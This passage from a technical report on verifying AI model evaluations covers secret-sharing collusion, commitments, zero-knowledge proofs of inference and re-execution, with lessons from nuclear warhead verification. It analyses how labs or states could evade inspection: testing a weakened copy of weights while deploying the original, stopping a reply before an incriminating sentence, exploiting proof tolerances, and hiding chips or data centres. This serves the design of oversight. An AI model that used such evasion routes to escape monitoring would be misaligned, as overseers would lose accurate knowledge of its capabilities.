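| Two states and a neutral host, honest majority | Any two hosts | Any two hosts |

### Why pooling leaves no trace

A party that alters a share during a protocol changes what the others receive, so they can design a check for it. But if a party copies its share to someone else, the protocol still runs correctly, every tag matches, and the honest participants see exactly what they would have seen otherwise. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) write in *Secret Sharing with Snitching* that unless the owner of a shared secret watches the channel between the holders, the owner cannot tell that they have pooled their shares, let alone prove it to a judge.

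Colluding hosts can forge a score only before the verifier opens the result, but they can pool their shares to read the inputs at any later time if they kept them. Integrity therefore depends on how the hosts behave for a few hours, while confidentiality depends on how they behave for as long as the shares exist and the secret matters. During that time a government may fall, two rivals may become allies, or a host may be hacked. Weights lose much of their value as better models appear, but facts about a military programme can stay sensitive for decades.

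Deterrence works reasonably well against covert cheating but fails against undetectable collusion, because a cheat who has no chance of being caught expects to gain however large the penalty is. The MIRI working paper relies on covert deterrence when it argues that random sampling is effective because a single mistake exposes a cheat who must stay hidden. Sampling works on computations that leave records on monitored machines, but two hosts who exchange shares on a memory stick leave no such record.

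Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When One Leak Pays Forever*, calculate how large the penalty for a detected leak must be to deter it. Their main example is a committee that jointly holds the key to encrypted financial transactions and could sell it to a trader. In their model, a group is deterred exactly when its penalty is at least the total value of what one leak exposes, with later gains discounted.

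Suppose an inspectorate encrypts 60 monthly sets of test questions under one key, split between two hosts, and each set is worth 1 to a buyer. Without discounting, a leak in the first month is worth 60, so the penalty must be at least 60. If each month has its own key and a leak opens only that month's questions, a penalty of 1 is enough. Lin and colleagues count the penalty as the fine multiplied by the chance of tracing the leak. If that chance is 1%, the fine must be 6,000 with a single key or 100 with monthly keys, and if the leak can't be traced, no fine is large enough.

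Lin and colleagues assume that a successful leak becomes public and that the leakers then drop out. That is reasonable if the key is for sale to traders, but not if an intelligence service holds it. Changing keys also protects weights less than it protects questions, because anyone who has combined one month's shares keeps the model even if the laboratory splits its weights afresh every month.

### Sharing control over a flow of information

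Bluemke and colleagues recommend MPC for sharing control over information, but how well it works depends on the threshold and on who the parties are. In one of their examples, funding bodies, partners in a research network and groups that protect vulnerable people share control of a sensitive model, and researchers can use it only when several of these parties approve.

Suppose five such bodies hold shares and any three can act. The cryptography alone stops one or two of them from running an unapproved test or reading the weights, which is an improvement over giving the model to a single custodian. But any three can together run whatever test they like or reconstruct the weights. The cryptography cannot distinguish three bodies approving a legitimate study from three bodies stealing the model. Preventing theft by three bodies therefore depends on some mixture of law, reputation and self-interest,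 which the cryptography was supposed to supplement.

The same paper describes a "recursive oversight problem", in which an overseer who can see everything also needs oversight. MPC reduces this problem because three of the five bodies would have to collude to see everything, which is harder to arrange than corrupting one official. If all five are in one country and depend on its government for money or legal status, such a coalition may already exist. The claim therefore holds for a stated threshold and for hosts that would be hard to bring under one authority.

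### Countermeasures and their limits

The usual safeguard against collusion is to choose hosts with opposed interests, which works best when neither host wants the data. ISRG is a good host for browser statistics because it has little use for them and its reputation depends on handling them properly. States are poor hosts for their rivals' data because that data is among the things they most want.

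*More parties* make a coalition harder to assemble, but De Viti and colleagues report that running time and network traffic often grow faster than the number of parties, and that the common software is mature mainly for two or three. They advise using the smallest group that protects against the threat. Adding hosts also adds little protection if they belong to the same bloc. Nine national hosts with an honest-majority protocol can tolerate four colluders, so the five members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance could read everything if each ran a host. A protocol that tolerates eight colluders out of nine would prevent that, but then any one country could stop the computation.

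*Tracing* is meant to identify whoever leaked a share. In *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, Goyal, Song and Srinivasan imagine a collector who advertises online for shares of someone's secret, pays well and promises the sellers immunity. Traceable schemes are meant to remove that immunity. In *Towards Public Tracing*, Dey, Hajra and colleagues (2026) consider corrupt servers that are too few to recover the secret but build a device that will output it once someone adds the missing shares. Investigators who get hold of the device can trace it to those servers. The paper's own scheme needs no special investigator with a private key, because enough of the servers can do the tracing together and anyone can check the result. But two states that hold both shares between them do not need to build a device or sell anything, so investigators would have nothing to trace.

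*Snitching* goes further by trying to turn colluders against each other. Dziembowski and colleagues explain that having the owner sign every share would not reliably produce proof of a leak, because colluders can strip off the signatures or run MPC among themselves to extract the secret without showing each other their shares. Their scheme makes reconstruction depend on a huge number of hash computations, which a single machine can do easily but which are too slow to run inside MPC. Any successful illegal reconstruction then leaves at least one colluder with proof against another, which it can take to a judge. Honest holders are safe from false accusations, even if the owner and all the other holders conspire against them. The judge can be a program on a blockchain that confiscates deposits, or a public noticeboard if the holders care about their reputations.

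This might deter two rival states from colluding to read a smaller country's secret, since either could later expose the other. It would not help when a single adversary controls enough shares to reconstruct the secret, as would a government with authority over both hosts or a state that had stolen its rival's share. Dziembowski and colleagues say that security is impossible in that situation because the adversary has nobody to betray it. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) strengthened the scheme to cover colluders who can use a trusted third party, but it still requires that there be no large coalition of parties who trust one another.

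The scheme is also an awkward fit for inspections. It is meant for secrets that will later become public, such as sealed bids, whereas a laboratory never wants its weights published. It is also designed so that running MPC on the shares produces evidence of wrongdoing, but the hosts of a private test have to run MPC on the shares. It seems better suited to storing a secret between inspections than to computing on it.

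*Hardware isolation* would keep each share inside a device designed not to export it. Lin and colleagues show that this is not enough, because a host can hand over the whole device. They require each device to decrypt only the current period's data, and the system to revoke and replace the device once a leak becomes public. A leak that stays secret triggers no replacement, and a state that hosts a device has years to attack it in private.

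*Deletion duties* shorten the time in which hosts can pool their shares. Nobody can prove that no copy survives, but an honest host that deletes its share has nothing left for a government to seize or a hacker to steal later. The number of honest deletions needed depends on the sharing scheme. When two hosts hold 55 and 58, one honest deletion destroys the secret for good. With three replicated hosts, two must delete honestly, because any two hosts hold all three pieces between them. Deletion can also conflict with checking, since a verifier may want to reopen a suspicious result years later.

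The strongest protection is for the owner of a secret to hold a share itself. The laboratory in the smaller country could split its weight of 12 into 55, 20 and 38, give the first two to the large states and keep the 38. If State A and State B pooled their shares, they would get 75, which is compatible with every possible weight. The laboratory would then have to take part in the computation on its own machines, under a protocol that stays secure even if two of the three parties collude. That protocol would need malicious security because the laboratory is also the suspect, and the laboratory could halt the test at any time.

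The MIRI working paper proposes that confidential data never leave the monitored facility, "not even in encrypted form". The verifier receives only commitments, and the prover keeps the underlying records in its own building until the verifier asks for a sample. Because the scheme doesn't split secrets between hosts, foreign hosts have no shares to pool, but the verifier has to trust whatever examines the records inside the prover's facility.

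## False inputs and undeclared computation

Even if nobody colludes and every machine runs the agreed program, the result still depends on the laboratory's inputs. Suppose the laboratory's model scores 70, and the laboratory trains a copy to forget enough biology that it scores 40. It keeps serving customers with the original weights, W, but enters the copy's weights, W′, in the test. Every cryptographic check passes, because W′ does score 40. The inspectorate correctly learns that f(W′, Q) = 40 and then permits the release of W, which scores 70.

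No improvement to the protocol can detect a laboratory that deploys W but submits W′. An honest laboratory that has only W′ and deploys it would submit the same file, so the inspectorate would receive the same messages from both. To tell them apart, it needs evidence from outside the test, for example from the servers that answer customers.

### What a commitment ties down

To commit to its weights, the laboratory can append a long random number to them and run the result through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. The random number matters most for secrets with few possible values. If the laboratory hashed its score without one, the inspectorate could hash all 101 possible scores and see which matched.

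If the laboratory publishes its commitment on Monday and the test takes place on Friday, it cannot try five models on the questions and submit the one that does worst. But it can still commit to W′ on Monday. The commitment will then match on Friday and at every later inspection, while customers go on using W.

A commitment shows only that two files are the same, so it helps when one of them comes from the deployed service. Scher and Thiergart propose hashing the weights and code inside a secure enclave both during the test and in deployment, then comparing the hashes. MIRI's *Summary*, a short 2026 account of their report, notes that this could catch a laboratory that secretly submits a weaker model for testing. Scher and Thiergart consider the method nearly solved in principle, but they doubt that existing chips would withstand a state's attempts to forge the result.

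Exact matching also causes trouble for honest laboratories, because developers often modify a model between outside testing and release, and any modification produces a different string. Scher and Thiergart suggest cryptographic audit trails that could show that one model descends from another with only a few changes. However, the training that turned W into W′ might also count as a few changes, so a treaty would have to specify which changes require a new test.

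A digital signature can bring outside evidence into the protocol. Someone signs the weights with a secret key, and the parties check the signature inside the encrypted computation, so the inspectorate learns that the weights are validly signed without seeing them. The signature shows who vouched for the weights and that nobody has altered them since. If the laboratory signs its own weights, it can sign W′, and the signature only makes it harder for the laboratory to deny later that it submitted W′. A signature from an auditor who copied the weights from a working server would be much better evidence, as long as the signed message included the date and the server. Otherwise the laboratory could reuse a genuine signature from when it deployed a weaker model.

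Commitments made at the time of use make cheating harder. Suppose that whenever the laboratory answers a customer, it immediately sends the inspectorate one string for the weights and another for the request and answer. If it records W, the string won't match the weights in the test. If it records W′ but runs W, anyone who later reruns the request on W′ may get a different answer from the one the customer received. Customers have their own copies of the answers, so the laboratory cannot secretly change them. The MIRI working paper proposes taking the commitments from taps on the network cables, so that the laboratory does not write its own record.

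These later spot checks work only if W and W′ behave differently on the requests that the inspectorate picks, and the two models might give the same cake recipe word for word. A checker could instead compare the numbers that the model computes for each possible next word, since almost any change to the weights shifts them slightly. But the rerun would have to reproduce the original arithmetic very closely, and because it uses the secret weights, it would have to run on a machine that both sides accept.

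Scher and Thiergart also suggest that evaluators repeat their tests through the public service to check whether the model performs as before. Using the secret questions there would reveal them to the laboratory, so the inspectorate would have to use harmless ones, which W′ may answer as well as W does. Baker and colleagues add that a dishonest developer might recognize the testers from their prompts or internet addresses, and that such checks miss any model the public cannot use, such as one that runs cyberattacks for a government.

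### Satellite operators and the incentive to tell the truth

Checks on inputs matter less when a false input harms whoever enters it. In 2009 a working Iridium communications satellite collided with a defunct Russian satellite, Cosmos 2251. Operators could predict collisions better if they shared precise orbits, but companies and armed forces often want to keep them secret. Cryptographers have therefore proposed that operators enter their orbits into an MPC protocol that reveals only the risk of a collision.

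Suppose, to simplify, that two satellites will cross the same line at noon, one at kilometre 410 and the other at kilometre 412, and the protocol gives a warning if they will be less than 5 kilometres apart. If the first operator enters 430 to hide its satellite's position, the protocol correctly computes a distance of 18 kilometres and gives no warning. Neither operator changes course, and the one that lied may lose its satellite. If the lie hides a one-in-1,000 chance of losing a satellite worth $200 million, the operator's expected loss is $200,000. Ground radars and telescopes also track satellites, so others could notice a large misstatement.

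These incentives do not rule out every lie. An operator could enter a false position close to a rival's satellite to make the rival waste fuel avoiding a collision. It could also enter a series of false positions and use the warnings to locate a secret satellite, so the protocol would have to limit the number of queries. An operator that valued secrecy more than its satellite might also lie or decline to take part.

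The laboratory's incentives are the reverse of the satellite operator's. By reporting a false score of 40, the laboratory gets permission to release its model, and other people may bear most of the resulting harm.

### Warheads and two kinds of assurance

Nuclear arms-control specialists have worked on the problem of false inputs for decades. When a state agrees to dismantle warheads, an inspector has to decide whether the objects the state presents are real warheads. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) warns that a state could dismantle hoaxes and keep its real warheads in a secret reserve. The inspector cannot look inside the objects because warhead designs are closely guarded secrets.

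*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of assurance about the equipment used to measure a warhead. *Certification* gives the host, the state that owns the warhead, confidence that the equipment is safe near a weapon and does not store or transmit secrets. *Authentication* gives the inspector confidence that the equipment works as expected and that nobody has tampered with it. In the terms used for AI, certification concerns confidentiality and authentication concerns integrity.

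Since the early 1990s, engineers have tried to satisfy both sides with information barriers. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* describes them as systems that process secret data from a radiation detector and display only a pass or a fail. Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States developed CIVET, which combined a high-resolution gamma-ray detector with a computer that kept no permanent record. Sandia National Laboratories built the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), which used a simpler detector and compared an object's gamma rays with a stored reference.

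A pass light reveals almost nothing about the warhead, but it gives the inspector very little evidence. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) points out that information barriers shift the verification problem to software and electronics, which may have hidden functions and need checking themselves.

Early systems for verifying warheads checked attributes, such as whether an object contained more than an agreed mass of plutonium. A hoax could have all the chosen attributes, so researchers moved to templates, in which the inspector compares each object with one known to be genuine. In 2014 Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a template method that never produces the secret measurement in readable form. The host secretly loads each detector with some bubbles, then sends neutrons through an object into the detectors, which record the neutrons as additional bubbles.

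Suppose the genuine warhead adds 300 bubbles at a certain position, and the host loads 700 beforehand to bring the total to 1,000. The inspector sees 1,000 at every position for every genuine warhead and learns nothing about the 300. A hoax that adds 450 bubbles brings the total to 1,150, so it fails. Real counts vary randomly, but the method makes the variation look the same whatever the object is.

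The host could cheat by loading only 550 bubbles into the detector meant for the hoax. To catch this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set goes behind the template and which behind the object under test. If the set meant for the hoax goes behind the template, the template gives 850 and the hoax gives 1,150. The host has a one in two chance of escaping detection in each round, and a less than one in 1,000 chance of escaping it in ten independent rounds.

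In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) showed in a neutron experiment that a physical zero-knowledge method can confirm that two objects match without revealing their shape or composition. In *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, Turturica and Iancu (2023) object that the method cannot identify isotopes, so a hoax with the right shape and the wrong material might pass.

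The template also has to be real. If the host supplies a hoax as the template and then presents identical hoaxes, every total is 1,000. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes that the usefulness of every template measurement "hinges on the authenticity of the template". *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* suggests using a random warhead taken from a deployed missile on a surprise visit, because a state's deterrent depends on having real warheads there. Inspectors of AI systems could similarly arrive unannounced and take a commitment to the weights from a server that is answering customers.

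An inspection still needs a genuine template even if the measurement is encrypted. Turturica and Iancu trained a neural network on simulated measurements to judge whether two objects match, then ran a reduced version under homomorphic encryption. The reduced version used one of 900 points in the scan and one of eight detectors, and was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 100% without encryption. Under their protocol, the inspector must still bring a warhead "authenticated by other means", and an independent authority must supervise the procedure.

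Both certification and authentication have proved difficult. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* says that fear of leaks has kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years. But a host can protect itself with crude physical measures, such as a shielded room and a display with a single light, while the inspector has to rely on the internal workings of a machine that an adversary may have altered. Certification gives the adversary an opportunity to alter it. Under New START, the US–Russian treaty signed in 2010, inspectors who supplied their own equipment had to send it to the host country 30 days in advance. The host could partly take it apart during an eight-hour examination with the inspector present, and stored it between uses. Inspectors mainly checked that the detectors responded to a known radioactive source.

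Vavrek and colleagues consider authentication an open problem. Hashing the source code is not enough, because a tampered setting could make the correct code load a malicious library. They propose feeding the equipment a secret series of random settings before the host receives it, repeating the series afterward, and comparing the outputs. In a demonstration with a gamma-ray detector, this exposed both types of tampering they tried. Others have tried simpler equipment. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) reports an analog barrier that cleared genuine highly enriched uranium and rejected a depleted-uranium hoax. It argues that nobody can yet fully inspect the tiny circuits of modern digital chips, which is also a problem for relying on AI chips to report on themselves.

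### Computation that nobody declared

Inspectors could authenticate every warhead a state presents and still miss any it has hidden. Similarly, a proof that an output came from a certain computation remains valid even if the laboratory runs undeclared computations elsewhere.

Suppose the laboratory declares a data centre with 5,000 chips, which provide 3.6 million chip-hours over 30 days. If inspectors confirm declared work that used 3.5 million, the remaining 100,000 could have kept about 139 chips busy all month. Baker and colleagues propose looking for such gaps by measuring power use with sensors and checking for declared jobs that seem unnecessarily slow. This accounting is harder in practice because chips often repeat operations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run declared at 10<sup>25</sup> operations that actually took 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

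If the laboratory has another 5,000 chips in an undeclared building, these accounts can still balance without them. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors would reliably find the building. They estimate that 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and that about 500 data centres already have more than 10 megawatts. A state could spread a run that needs 100,000 chips over 20 sites of 5,000 chips each. They think a state determined to cheat could afford this even if it made the run 30% more expensive.

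They would therefore track chips from the factory onward, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could then look for missing chips instead of hidden buildings. Suppose factory records show that a country received a million chips, and inspectors find 940,000 in declared data centres and proof that 20,000 were scrapped. The missing 40,000 would be enough to fill eight hidden sites of 5,000 chips each. The count has to be very accurate, because a 1% error in the factory records is 10,000 chips, enough for two such sites. Millions of chips were also sold before anyone began tracking them.

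Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 how long various measures would take to design and put in place.

| Measure | Feasibility | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors counting chips in data centres | High | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images of construction | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves data centres | High | Under 2 years |
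| Accounting for chip-hours | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Checking that the tested and deployed models match | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Chips that prove their location by how fast they answer signals | High | 2–4 years |
| Secure monitoring devices added to chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

Scher and Thiergart use "high" to mean that they know of no major technical obstacle and "medium" to mean that some innovation is needed. They estimate the times assuming political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of the estimates, so the table is more useful for comparing measures than for predicting dates.

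Baker and colleagues would also follow chips from manufacture to destruction by inspecting random samples, installing cameras and giving each chip a hard-to-forge identifier. They treat satellite images and inspections of suspicious sites as supplements, because a state could put a data centre underground or disguise it as something else. To detect hidden sites, they rely more on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and espionage. For example, a state that built a data centre underwater might have to hire one of the few companies with relevant experience, and an employee might reveal the project.

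Governments could introduce whistleblower programmes and interviews with relatively little preparation. By contrast, Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent the technical measures until research makes substantial progress. It is uncertain how well the human measures would work. Published credits name 287 contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Gemini, so a secret project of similar size would have many potential informants. But a state could use a small, closely watched team, and Baker and colleagues warn that AI may reduce the number of people needed.

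The MIRI working paper argues that rival states can check each other without any chip that both trust. A reader objected that they would at least need a trusted way to track chips, since a government and its companies could build data centres that the verifier knows nothing about. The author agreed and called this a very important upstream problem, but left it outside the paper's scope because the solutions seemed more political than technical.

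That is a reasonable limit for an engineering design, but it leaves out a likely way of cheating. The paper assumes that a government may collude with all its companies, and together they would find it especially easy to hide a data centre. Monitoring declared machines still has value, because it forces a cheat to divert thousands of chips, and a count may show that they are missing.

Baker (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that international inspections designed around declared nuclear facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections, and governments responded by greatly strengthening the system. Inspectors now use tips from national intelligence agencies and, under newer agreements, can investigate suspicious sites more easily. Baker finds no known major failure of the strongest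 version of the system, though undiscovered violations would not appear in that record.

Governments also have to decide how much undetected cheating they can tolerate. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, which required intrusive inspection. Daley argues that a zero-knowledge protocol can limit what it reveals but cannot determine how much remaining risk a government should accept. In the chip count, a government would have to decide whether it could accept an error large enough to hide two data centres.

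## Proofs and repeated computation as sources of integrity

An inspectorate can confirm the result of a declared computation mainly by checking a cryptographic proof supplied by the laboratory or by having someone run the computation again and compare the results. A proof can hide the weights but takes many times the computing power of the original computation. Rerunning the computation takes far less, but whoever does it sees the weights and the questions.

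### How a proof of inference works

Inference means running a trained model. The laboratory can prove one answer in six steps:

1. It publishes a commitment c to its weights w.
2. Both sides agree on a circuit C, which lists every addition, multiplication and table look-up that the model performs.
3. The inspectorate sends a question x.
4. The laboratory runs the model, gets an answer y, and keeps every intermediate number.
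5. It commits to those intermediate numbers. Random challenges then test whether they fit with one another, with x and y, and with the weights behind c.
6. It sends y and a short proof, which the inspectorate checks using only c, C, x and y.

If the check passes, the inspectorate can conclude that the weights behind c, run through C on x, give y.

Step 5 saves the inspectorate from repeating the arithmetic. For example, one layer of the model might combine the question, represented by the numbers 8 and 3, with two rows of weights, (2, 5) and (4, 1). The outputs are 2 × 8 + 5 × 3 = 31 and 4 × 8 + 1 × 3 = 35. To check them, the inspectorate picks two random multipliers, such as 6 and 10, and uses them to merge the rows into one, (6 × 2 + 10 × 4, 6 × 5 + 10 × 1) = (52, 40). If the outputs are correct, 52 × 8 + 40 × 3 must equal 6 × 31 + 10 × 35, and both are 536. If the laboratory reports 30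 instead of 31, the second sum is 530 and the check fails. This saves nothing with only two rows, but a layer with 1,000 rows of 1,000 weights takes a million multiplications to compute and, once the rows are merged, only 2,000 to check.

If the laboratory knew the multipliers before fixing its outputs, it could falsely report 36 and 32, which also give 536. Proof systems therefore make it commit to its numbers first, then derive the multipliers from a hash of what it committed to. The merged row would also reveal something about the weights, so a full proof system has the laboratory prove such values against c and masks what the verifier sees.

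*Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) lists three properties that such a proof needs. Completeness means that honest proofs pass, and soundness means that false ones practically never do. A Verify procedure under homomorphic encryption needs both of these too. The third property, zero knowledge, means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true. Completeness here is different from the completeness of coverage in premise 4.

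If the laboratory proves all 100 test answers, the five premises stand as follows.

| Premise | What the proofs establish |
|---|---|
| 1. Secrets stayed hidden | The weights stay hidden, but the laboratory has to see the questions to build the proofs |
| 2. Agreed program ran | Settled: the answers are the ones the agreed program gives |
| 3. Real model and questions | The answers come from the weights behind c, which may not be the weights customers use |
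| 4. Nothing left out | Open |
| 5. True verdict arrived | Settled, because anyone with the answers, the marking scheme and the proofs can work out the score |

The laboratory could hide the questions from itself by proving a computation on encrypted data, but this method is still far too slow for a large model. If the laboratory saw a score of 70 and sent no proofs, the rule would have to count that as a failure, as it would an interrupted MPC run.

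Proofs for ordinary customers' answers would narrow the gap in premise 3. The laboratory could still commit to W′, the copy with its biology knowledge removed, but it would then have to serve W′ to every customer who demanded a proof. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) proposes this arrangement, in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. Anthropic is one of the companies such checks would cover.

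### What proofs cost

In 2024 a system called zkLLM proved one pass of the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, an open language model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports a proving time of 803 seconds, after 986 seconds of preparing commitments. At one pass per token, proving a 2,000-token reply would take more than 18 days. ZKTorch, a more general 2025 tool that can produce proofs for many kinds of model, was slower, needing 2,646 seconds per token for the seven-billion-weight Llama 2. zkLLM takes 388 seconds on a model of that size, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

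Proving became much more efficient in 2026. VerInf, an open-source system, proved a forward pass of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for any one token. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), gives VerInf's hardware and timings. In November Anthropic released FlashProve, which proves inference for the same model. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) lists its costs. The same month, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described a prover for models with about 30 billion weights.

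| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,000 | One Nvidia DGX Spark | 14.3 hours | 93.6 GB | 17.7 hours |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024 | One Nvidia H100 | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | 17 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | One Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB | 19 seconds |

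The DGX Spark is a desktop machine, so part of the gap between VerInf and FlashProve comes from hardware. The 9 seconds is also an average over a batch. *Maverick* (2026), which describes a different checking method and shares the Llama model's name, cites 58.8 seconds for a single FlashProve proof.

With FlashProve, one chip could prove the answers to a 100-question multiple-choice test in under 20 minutes, with up to 1,024 tokens per question, and the inspectorate could check the proofs in about half an hour. Written answers of 200 tokens each would take one chip a little over two days, because by default each FlashProve proof covers only one new token. Generating answers of the same length under homomorphic encryption would take one chip about a year, even with a far smaller model. Proving is faster because the laboratory computes on unencrypted numbers and only has to prove the arithmetic.

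FlashProve also has an option that covers every token of a stored reply, using a looser criterion. According to Solberg, this option does not check the provider's random sampling of tokens, and it accepts a truncated reply as complete. In a test of dangerous skills, a laboratory could stop the model just before an incriminating sentence. Solberg's proofs cover the whole reply, including the random sampling and the stopping rule, but they are not zero-knowledge. He calculates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model's weights, and offers the system for open models and for auditors. An inspectorate would want FlashProve's secrecy and Sable's coverage, but neither system yet provides both.

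Soundness also depends on the code. Anthropic's team wrote FlashProve's completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. Pogorelec reports that the paper, the Lean version and the running code may still differ. The slow reference verifier, written in Lean, agreed with the fast one on every test proof, but nobody has formally verified the prover. A mistake in the prover could leak the weights or make honest proofs fail, but only a mistake in the verifier, or in the statement it checks, would let a false answer through.

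*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that proving an answer with FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much time on graphics chips as producing it. No laboratory would accept that for all its traffic. If an inspectorate demanded proofs for one answer in 1,000, chosen after the answers were produced, proving would add 7% to 9.5% to the computing time. Naci Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets a target below 10%, and ideally below 1%, for the cost of verification relative to the hardware it monitors. It treats re-execution as the main plan and proofs as a back-up until they mature.

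Proofs can already cover whole evaluations in principle. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) combines proofs of a private model's outputs over a dataset into an attestation of its benchmark score.

Training is much harder to prove, because a training run processes trillions of tokens and continually changes the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note that regulators increasingly use total training compute to decide which models need oversight, but must rely on companies' own reports. They add that, according to recent analyses of AI governance, zero-knowledge proofs are promising but currently impractical at the scale of the largest models. Even if proving a training step added no more overhead than FlashProve adds to inference, proving a whole run would take 70 to 95 times the chip time of the run itself, so a practical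 scheme would probably have to prove only a small random sample of the steps.

### Rounded numbers and public designs

Language models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a limited number of digits. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding a second 4 again changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The answer depends on the order of the additions, and graphics chips vary that order.

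A proof needs one definite answer, so most systems replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers and prove that version's computation. Proof systems calculate modulo a large prime, which can let a wrong answer pass. Modulo 101, for example, 96 and 197 are the same, so a laboratory could claim that 12 × 8 = 197. Solberg prevents this by limiting the values at every step to keep both sides of each equation below the prime, which is about 2.1 billion in his system.

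The whole-number version is a slightly different model. On a standard text collection, Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's version differs from the 16-bit original on 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. The effect on test scores is smaller. Two other models Solberg converted stay within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But a one-point difference could turn a violation at 51 into a pass at 50, so a rule that relies on such proofs should require the laboratory to serve the version it proves. Solberg converts the original weights with a fixed program, and anyone with those weights can repeat the conversion. If the weights were secret, the laboratory would also have to prove that it had used that program and had not weakened the model's ability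 in biology during the conversion.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid the substitute by checking the ordinary floating-point computation. The provider commits to a record of its work, and the proof checks a random sample of blocks against a permitted rounding error. At the default setting, a provider can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens in every reply, and still be certain to pass. Song chose these limits to catch companies that save money by running a cheaper model, and explicitly excludes small changes to the text. An inspectorate needs to catch those changes, because replacing the last line of a long, correct answer could make it wrong. Lowering the tolerated share of cheating from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the proving time by a factor of about 6.6.

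Proofs can also reveal a model's design. The verifier has to know which circuit it is checking, and the circuit shows how many layers the model has, how wide they are and how it divides its work. FlashProve and Sable ran on models whose designs were already public, but leading laboratories keep theirs secret, and a rival state could learn something from them. A laboratory could pad its circuit to a standard size, but it would then have to prove steps that do nothing. Song's system hides many details within a published size class, but Song leaves hiding the type of architecture to later work.

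### Running the computation again

Re-execution needs no new mathematics. The laboratory keeps a record of its work, and a checker later repeats some of the recorded computations and compares the results. For an ordinary request, the record must contain the input and output text, the version of the weights, the numerical format and the sampling settings, including the random seed. Cankaya wants enough evidence to identify every pass through a model and tie it to the hardware and time. He would start with the input and output tokens, and add hashes of the model's internal values if two different computations could give the same text.

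Checking a model's reply takes less work than generating it. The model generates one token at a time, but a checker who already has the text can get the model's scores for every position in one pass. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times. Because the checker predicts each token from the text the laboratory recorded, one early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison.

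Checking a computation by repeating it is difficult because honest reruns can give different results. A server groups requests into batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Results also vary with the chip model and software version. In models like Llama 4 Maverick, which send each token to a few specialised parts, other customers' requests can affect where a token goes. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model, given the same input 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different outputs.

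Token-DiFR handles rounding differences between honest machines statistically. It relies on a common way of choosing tokens, in which the computer uses a seed to generate a random number for each candidate, adds it to the candidate's score, and takes the highest total. Suppose the model gives "yes" a score of 2.0 and "no" a score of 1.5, and the seed adds 0.1 and 0.9. "No" wins by 2.4 to 2.1. If the laboratory's record has "yes" instead, the checker, who uses the same seed, records a difference of 0.3. Rounding normally moves the scores by much less, so honest machines disagree only when two candidates almost tie. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The checker averages the differences over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is higher than honest machines produce.

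With 300 tokens of output, the method separated the true model from a copy compressed to four bits per weight with an AUC above 0.999. The AUC is the chance that a random batch from the altered model looks more suspicious than a random honest one, not the share of cheats caught at a given alarm level. A second method, which compares compressed summaries of the model's internal values, reached the same AUC with two tokens. It cannot check the random choices made in generating text, because a laboratory could write any text, run the model over it and record the matching values. Small changes were harder to catch. For one model, a slight increase in randomness was hard to detect when honest runs came from two different types of chip.

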